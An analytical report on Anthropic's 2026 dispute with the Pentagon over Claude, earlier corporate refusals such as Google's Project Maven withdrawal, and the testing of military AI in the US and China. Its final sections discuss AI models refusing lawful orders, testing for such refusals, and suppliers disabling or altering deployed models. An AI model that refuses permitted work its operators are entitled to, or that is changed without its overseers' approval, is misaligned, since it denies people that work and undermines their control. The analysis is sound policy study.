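If the Pentagon had simply stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. The designation and the orders of February threatened far more. Anthropic told Lin that they could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, it would be ten times the maximum value of the agreement. A company that saw just a 10% chance of such punishment would therefore expect to lose as much from the punishment as from the cancelled contract:

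10% × $2 billion = $200 million

Lin's injunction prevented much of this harm, so the actual losses are less certain. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner, which had been spending millions of dollars a year on Claude, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although the agency is civilian.

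The September ruling leaves contractors unsure what they may do. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers had said before Lin's injunction that the § 3252 designation still let contractors use Claude for non-military work, and even to write software for the Pentagon. They did not say the same about § 4713. Steptoe said in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, but had suggested a ban on some systems that might go further than the law allows.

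Anthropic has nonetheless lost military work. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbade its use for battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two restrictions described in Lin's order. But the government has not stopped dealing with the company altogether. News reports in April, cited by Lin, said the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

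Anthropic could also afford to refuse. When it sold shares to the public on 19 November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion. A start-up that earned half its revenue from defence contractors might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms before any judge heard its case.

### Corporate choice in the United States and China

The American government has more formal power to compel companies than comparisons with China usually suggest. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept a military order in peacetime. Chinese law does not clearly require companies to do the same, although officials there can pressure them without a legal requirement. Hegseth's threat was also an attempt to pressure Anthropic into changing its terms. Anthropic could reject it publicly because it expected to be able to contest an order in court.

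If Lin is right, the Trump administration also used its buying power to punish a critic, which is close to what many people suspect Chinese regulators did to Jack Ma. But Ma had no practical way to resist when regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, whereas Anthropic criticised the Pentagon, sued it, and completed its own share sale while the case continued. Trump had threatened criminal consequences, yet by April Amodei was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials.

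The clearest difference is access to independent courts. Lin blocked the president's order 27 days after he posted it, while Chinese law bars courts from reviewing acts of state in national defence. Even Chinese companies can challenge the US government in American courts. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit ruling that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company, though that ruling left the listing in place.

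Independent judges may still side with the government. The three who heard Anthropic's appeal in Washington were all Republican appointees, and Katsas had worked as a White House lawyer in Trump's first term, according to Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026). But Henderson dissented, so politics alone cannot explain the result, and the legal standard also mattered. If the majority's ruling stands, a company challenging a § 4713 designation must persuade judges that the Pentagon's fears are unreasonable, and a few refused questions at an agency can help the Pentagon defend those fears as reasonable.

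## What company refusals have changed

Anthropic lost military work because of its refusal, so another company facing the same choice would want to know what a refusal achieves. It might deny the armed forces a capability or only delay it. It might also change the terms on which other companies sell, or start a public debate that leads to new laws. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the best case to start with, because enough time has passed to see what the Pentagon did next.

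### What Google supplied to Project Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google won a contract that September through another company, ECS Federal, and kept its role quiet until journalists revealed it in March 2018. Executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

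According to The Next Web (2018), Google claimed it was only helping the Pentagon use TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, for non-offensive work on unclassified footage. The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a history of Maven, described a larger role in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted Google to supply algorithms to identify objects in drone video and a digital map to display them, "a kind of Google Earth for war". Officials denied at the time that Maven was meant to help with targeting, but Manson concluded that the people behind it had always intended this, so Google's employees were right to doubt Diane Greene's assurances.

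About 4,000 Google employees eventually signed the letter against Project Maven, and a dozen resigned (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. But Google did not cancel the existing contract, and it kept working on Maven until March 2019.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms after Google left Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven. Microsoft and Amazon were also happy to take Google's place. Cukor asked Palantir to build the map, and within about six months it had a pilot version of what became Maven Smart System. Google's departure thus helped Palantir, which had far fewer doubts about military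 work. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

Maven Smart System now combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen, where an officer can pick a target, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract by $795 million, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The system had more than 20,000 users then, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the number has since grown to about 80,000. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

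American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before, though Manson told Hendrix that AI was not necessarily the reason for the pace. Either way, Google's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting the capability.

Losing Google probably delayed Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use AI on drone video, but nobody has shown by how much. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not held up the work. His claim is true only if better software would have been ready, the drone's operators would have used it, and it would have changed their decision. Maven also had technical problems. Its first algorithms flickered on and off so distractingly in Somalia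 that special forces disconnected them, and the Maven team struggled to install software on old military networks.

### Google's changing policy

Days after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It did not rule out other military work, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

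The pledge lasted less than seven years. It limited what Google would sell during that time, but Google had written it and could withdraw it whenever its business or the politics changed, and no customer or employee could enforce it.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that, a day before Google confirmed the agreement, more than 580 employees urged Sundar Pichai to refuse. They argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on such networks, so it could be sure of avoiding harm only by refusing all classified work.

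That February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. The official reason was a lack of resources, although records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google was apparently willing to sell a general model that the military might use for targeting, but not to build the controls for a weapon.

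Google's withdrawal from the contest probably did not deny the Pentagon anything. Manson told Hendrix that xAI and Palantir were taking part and that OpenAI was supporting two bids. Anthropic had also applied unsuccessfully, which suggests it was more comfortable with research on autonomous drones than its public dispute implied. Google's withdrawal stayed secret for more than two months. Other companies may have quietly turned down projects that nobody else then took on, so the well-known refusals could make it look easier than it is for the Pentagon to find a replacement.

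### Replacing Claude

By 2026 Maven Smart System depended on Claude, the language model that let its users ask questions in ordinary English and search for patterns across thousands of detections. A second refusal therefore affected the same programme that Google had left.

On 1 May, nine weeks after Trump and Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to supply its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon evidently found willing companies easily. Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that one of the eight, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model.

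Installing the new models took longer. Emil Michael said that classified systems needed a lot of work before they could run another company's model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly finished, about seven months after the order. American forces kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war with Iran, so the Pentagon was never without a model.

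The seven months are also hard to blame on Anthropic's refusal, which covered only two uses. The Pentagon had to replace Claude everywhere because it chose to exclude the company altogether. No public evidence shows that the military was waiting to use Claude in a surveillance programme or an autonomous weapon, so nobody can say that the refusal prevented or delayed either one.

The dispute made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. Michael said it would never again rely on a single model. If one of eight suppliers refuses a job and each of the other seven has a 20% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is 79%, compared with 49% for the three in the earlier example. The real figure may be lower, since several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing and may not have a suitable model. Still, the next company to refuse will probably have less influence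 than Anthropic had.

### What the new contracts restrict

OpenAI agreed to its contract within hours of Anthropic's refusal, although it had said it shared Anthropic's objections. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and announced changes three days after signing it. According to Space War, the new wording was that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals". The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use the company's services.

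The table compares the terms that have become public.

| Supplier | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 agreement) | Mass surveillance prohibited | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Set by Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Intentional surveillance prohibited, "consistent with applicable laws" | OpenAI says its contract and cloud-only service rule them out | No known duty to remove them |
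| Google | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust them on request |
| The other six | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's surveillance ban has gaps. The word "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that the military collects while watching foreigners. The ban also refers to existing law, which lets agencies buy Americans' location records, one of Amodei's main complaints. Even so, OpenAI obtained a written limit on surveillance from a department that had demanded "all lawful uses", after public criticism that Anthropic's refusal had helped to provoke. This is the best evidence that a refusal can improve another company's terms.

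The improvement did not spread to Google. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google's agreement lacked even OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He cautioned that less was known about OpenAI's contract than about Google's, so other clauses might weaken OpenAI's guarantee. Google's agreement also gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. By late April the public was paying less attention, and Google could say that its competitors had already accepted similar terms.

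### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft's refusal in 2025 came closer to depriving a military customer of services. In August The Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After a review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

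By then the unit had reportedly moved its data. The Guardian said that up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings had left Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report, and that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, although this came from anonymous intelligence sources. Copying that much data at 100 gigabits per second takes about a week, and the unit had seven weeks between the report and Smith's announcement. Microsoft may have inconvenienced the unit and deprived it of some AI tools, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance.

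The case does show that a company can enforce a usage restriction on its own computers. Microsoft could switch off the services because it ran them, whereas Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. But Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed what the unit was doing. It said its review relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data. Outsiders would find it much harder to discover a similar use on a classified network.

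### Whether military work costs companies staff

Companies might refuse military work for fear of losing engineers. CSET surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a report published in 2020. More than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work. Even with a random sample, the survey's margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

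Few people have resigned. The dozen who left Google over Maven were at most about 0.3% of those who signed the 2018 letter. In 2026 around a thousand Google employees signed the letter against classified work, a quarter of the earlier number, although the company had roughly doubled in size. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, but Google went ahead with the work.

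Fewer signatures don't necessarily mean that employees now accept military work. A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Some staff had not heard about the new agreement. About a third of those who had signed by the time of the deal kept their names private for fear of retaliation. That fear had some basis, since Microsoft had dismissed several employee protesters the previous summer.

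Letters and resignations also don't show how many people never apply because they object to military work, or how many apply because they want to do that work. On the available evidence, a military contract seldom drives away many employees, but it could still harm a company if the few who leave are hard to replace.

### Effects on law and public debate

The 2018 protest by Google employees made the military use of commercial AI a public issue, but its most concrete result was a Google policy that the company has since dropped. The academics who supported the employees wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons. According to Kraus, governments have not even agreed on a definition of autonomy after more than a decade of talks at the United Nations.

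Anthropic's refusal has drawn more attention from Congress. In July 2026 Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight contracts, and asked whether he had offered any of the companies narrower terms than he had offered Anthropic. She complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, Harris and Cho reported that the dispute had made contractors cautious while public use of Claude surged. But Congress has so far not turned either of Anthropic's limits into law, and the appeals court's ruling in September may have made it easier for the Pentagon to punish the next refusal.

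### Whether a refusal has helped a rival

No public evidence shows that any of these refusals helped a rival state. To show that one did, a critic would need to identify something the American or Israeli armed forces lacked because a company refused, and demonstrate that an opponent benefited. Maven is evidence against such a claim. Google left the project, but by May 2022 an American army corps was using it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, 267 of them on the busiest day. China's armed forces have many suppliers of their own, and their progress did not depend on Google's departure.

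Secrecy makes this conclusion less certain, since the Pentagon probably wouldn't publish a weakness that an enemy could exploit. A delay might also matter greatly if a war began during it. But if replacing Claude left American forces worse off, Hegseth's decision to end all use of it would be a more direct cause than Anthropic's refusal of two uses.

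## Which military is more likely to field unreliable AI

Amodei refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current AI would make fatal mistakes. If he is right, the armed forces that automate soonest and test least will run the greatest risk. Drexel and Kelley's argument implies that China's forces would be the ones at greatest risk, since a Chinese officer has more to lose than an American one by reporting that a weapon doesn't work. But the Pentagon is openly in a hurry to deploy autonomous weapons and has cut the staff of the office that tests them.

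### Reasons to automate early or late

Dictators have reason to distrust their officers, who sometimes overthrow them. A ruler who fears a coup may want to replace soldiers with machines, which cannot join one. He may do so too soon if nobody dares to tell him how often the machines fail. But the same fear could make him delay adopting AI, because software that shows a colonel the whole battlefield makes it easier for the colonel to act without asking headquarters. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may hinder its use of AI that advises commanders.

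Both predictions could be right, each about a different kind of military AI. An authoritarian ruler might welcome a missile that finds its own target after he orders the launch, but distrust a program that helps a colonel decide when to fire.

In a democracy, courts, reporters and suppliers can object to an unreliable weapon and delay it. But voters dislike casualties, so elected governments have their own reason to send drones instead of soldiers. Officials can also classify a weapon's failures or weaken the tests that would reveal them.

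Haste does harm only if faulty systems get past testing. Let d be the chance that tests detect a serious fault, and b the chance that a detected fault blocks the system until someone fixes it:

share of faulty systems that reach the troops = 1 − d × b

The figures below are invented.

| | d | b | Share reaching the troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, strict rules | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Good tests, commanders in a hurry | 80% | 50% | 60% |
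| Poor tests, strict rules | 40% | 90% | 64% |
| Poor tests, commanders in a hurry | 40% | 50% | 80% |

An army that tests well but ignores half of the bad results does almost as badly as one with poor tests and strict rules. An army with bad testing can still field fewer faulty systems if it automates slowly. For example, if the most careful army had 100 faulty systems in development, 28 would reach its troops, compared with 16 for the least careful army if it had only 20 in development.

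### What the rules leave open

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials approve most such weapons before development and again before deployment.

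Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack from senior review, which would cover much of what Emil Michael wanted in his hypersonic missile example. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in an emergency.

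Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no clear definition. An officer who approves targets proposed by a computer can study the video and ask questions if he gets one every ten minutes, but at 30 a minute he has two seconds for each, and his approval is little more than a formality. The directive sets no limit on the pace, and it may not even treat the faster system as autonomous, because a person still approves each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

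Outsiders cannot judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. In 2023 a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*), and by 2026 the Pentagon had revealed little more (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

Trump ordered Hegseth on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also called for a classified annex. There was no public sign of a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country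 so that the ally would close its bases to American forces, a danger that matters most to a country with many allies.

The Pentagon had already approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a person currently initiates each action, but it also describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is describing future systems, but neither specifies which decisions are critical.

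China's stated position on autonomous weapons is narrow. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, Chinese diplomats listed five features of the weapons they thought the talks should address: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and evolve in ways that people do not expect. A drone with an off switch would fall outside this description, however badly it identified its targets. The paper also came from diplomats rather than the PLA. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noted that the PLA had not released official guidance on its concepts for AI-driven warfare.

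In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control, and their statement covers only the final decision. If an AI system misread radar signals and reported an attack, a president who retaliated would still be making a human decision. The statement also includes no means of checking that either country complies, and secrecy about nuclear forces would make checking difficult.

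In June 2026, a Senate committee tried to fill some of the American gaps. Liang reports that its draft defence bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not to choose nuclear targets, so it has much the same gap as the statement by Biden and Xi. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

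### Chinese experts' doubts

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the arms industry wrote 16. Many of the experts hoped AI would help China overtake the United States, but they also called it fragile and hard to explain or control. Some warned it could not tell soldiers from civilians. Others feared it would start or widen a war by mistake, and at least one worried about its use in nuclear command and early warning.

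Their complaints about data and testing are more specific. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA seldom digitised the military data it held on paper. Others said that the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. A drone may pass every test on its own and still fail in a swarm, so engineers must test it both ways.

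Most of these problems have little to do with China's form of government. The United States has more combat data because it has fought more wars, and Bresnick thinks its armed forces have similar trouble building AI that soldiers can trust.

The articles also show that fear does not completely silence Chinese military experts, at least when they write about general weaknesses rather than a particular weapon's failed tests. Bresnick treated the experts' recommendations as evidence of weaknesses because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. He could not tell whether they knew about the newest weapons or had any influence on the people who buy them.

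Nearly all of the experts wrote before ChatGPT was released, so their doubts about whether AI can reason are out of date. Their doubts about combat data are probably less outdated. Despite such doubts, the PLA published thousands of AI-related requests in 2023 and 2024.

### Weaker testing at the Pentagon

In 1983 Congress created an independent office to test whether weapons work in realistic conditions, so that the people who buy a weapon would not be the only ones to judge it. In May 2025 Hegseth, who considered some of the office's work redundant, ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. According to Liang, the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill would nevertheless make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

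The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, which is partly reassuring because it means those teams had looked for risks.

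Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

Cuts to testing lower d, the chance of finding a fault. Pressure to move fast can also lower b, the chance that a known fault stops deployment. In September 2026 Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using new equipment against enemy drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days. The order covers far more than AI. Moving this fast is sensible if enemy drones are killing soldiers now, but a short test may find little risk because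 it ended before the fault appeared.

Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary laws. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the Senate committee's bill includes a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. A command meant to spread autonomous weapons would then help decide whether they work, which is the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1983.

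The PLA may have worse conflicts of interest, but there is no public audit of its projects comparable to those by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO can at least tell voters that testing is weak, but it cannot make the Pentagon act. By 22 October, the Pentagon had carried out neither of the GAO's two recommendations, although it agreed with both.

### Failures on record

The best-documented deaths from automated targeting happened long before modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The software had misidentified both aircraft as missiles, and the person supervising each launch did not prevent it. A Pentagon advisory board found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust it.

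More recent failures have mostly been less deadly. Reuters reported that in July 2025 an unmanned boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and that another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. Special forces in Somalia had earlier disconnected Maven's flickering algorithms. They could do so because they had other ways to watch the video. A unit built around autonomous weapons may not have an alternative.

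In 2026 a strike on a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. The strike resembles Drexel's example of a weapon that mistakes a school for a bunker, but Bloomberg's report does not attribute it to AI, and a person with an outdated map could make the same error.

There is no similar public record of PLA failures. The PLA has fought no recent war in which its AI could have failed, and China has no free press to report training accidents. The American record is longer partly because others had a reason to reveal the failures. Britain, for example, lost two airmen in the Tornado and published its own inquiry.

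### Wrong targets and refused orders

Amodei and the Pentagon both worry about unreliable AI, but Amodei fears that a model will attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon fears that it will decline a lawful order, a danger that also troubled Judge Katsas. Trump's memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", which covers both failures. The memorandum uses a separate term, steerability, for the ability to shape a system's behaviour to pursue given objectives. A refusal is closer to a failure of steerability, since a model may refuse an order even if it identifies targets accurately. Obedience likewise doesn't ensure that a model will avoid hitting civilians.

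The Pentagon has good reason to take refusals seriously. If one soldier refuses an order, others can carry it out, but if every unit uses the same model, every copy may refuse at once. Every copy may also make the same targeting error, such as mistaking a certain kind of bus for a missile launcher. Still, the aim cannot be a model that never refuses, because armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders.

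| Failure | How to test for it | Protection if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Realistic scenes with known answers, including decoys and jamming | A person with time to check each target |
| Refused order | Lawful orders in varied wording, mixed with illegal ones | A second model, or staff who can do the work |
| Interference by the supplier | Running the model offline and testing each update | Military control over what it installs |

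Refusals are easier to test than targeting. If a model obeys 3,000 varied lawful orders in a row, the Pentagon can be about 95% confident that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000 orders of that kind. The same arithmetic applies to targeting only if the test scenes resemble the next battle, and the enemy will try to make that battle different. Chinese experts cited by Bresnick similarly said that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario.

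Reducing refusals can also increase mistakes. Suppose a model examines 10,000 possible targets, declines to judge 200, and gets 1% of the other 9,800 wrong, which is 98 mistakes. Engineers then retrain it to judge every target. If the 200 were ordinary cases, it will make about two more mistakes. If it had declined because the images were too unclear, and it now gets half of them wrong, it will make 100 more, roughly doubling the total. A tester who counts only refusals would see the same improvement in both cases.

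The Pentagon's response to Anthropic dealt mainly with refusals and interference. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which may discourage a supplier from objecting that its model isn't ready. With eight suppliers, commanders may be able to switch models if one refuses. But several models can make the same mistake about a target, particularly if developers trained them on similar images.

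The PLA can remove refusals more easily because its contractors can cheaply retrain an open Chinese model. The retrained model would be no better at telling a bus from a missile launcher, and the contractors would still need the combat data and test standards that Chinese experts said the PLA lacked.
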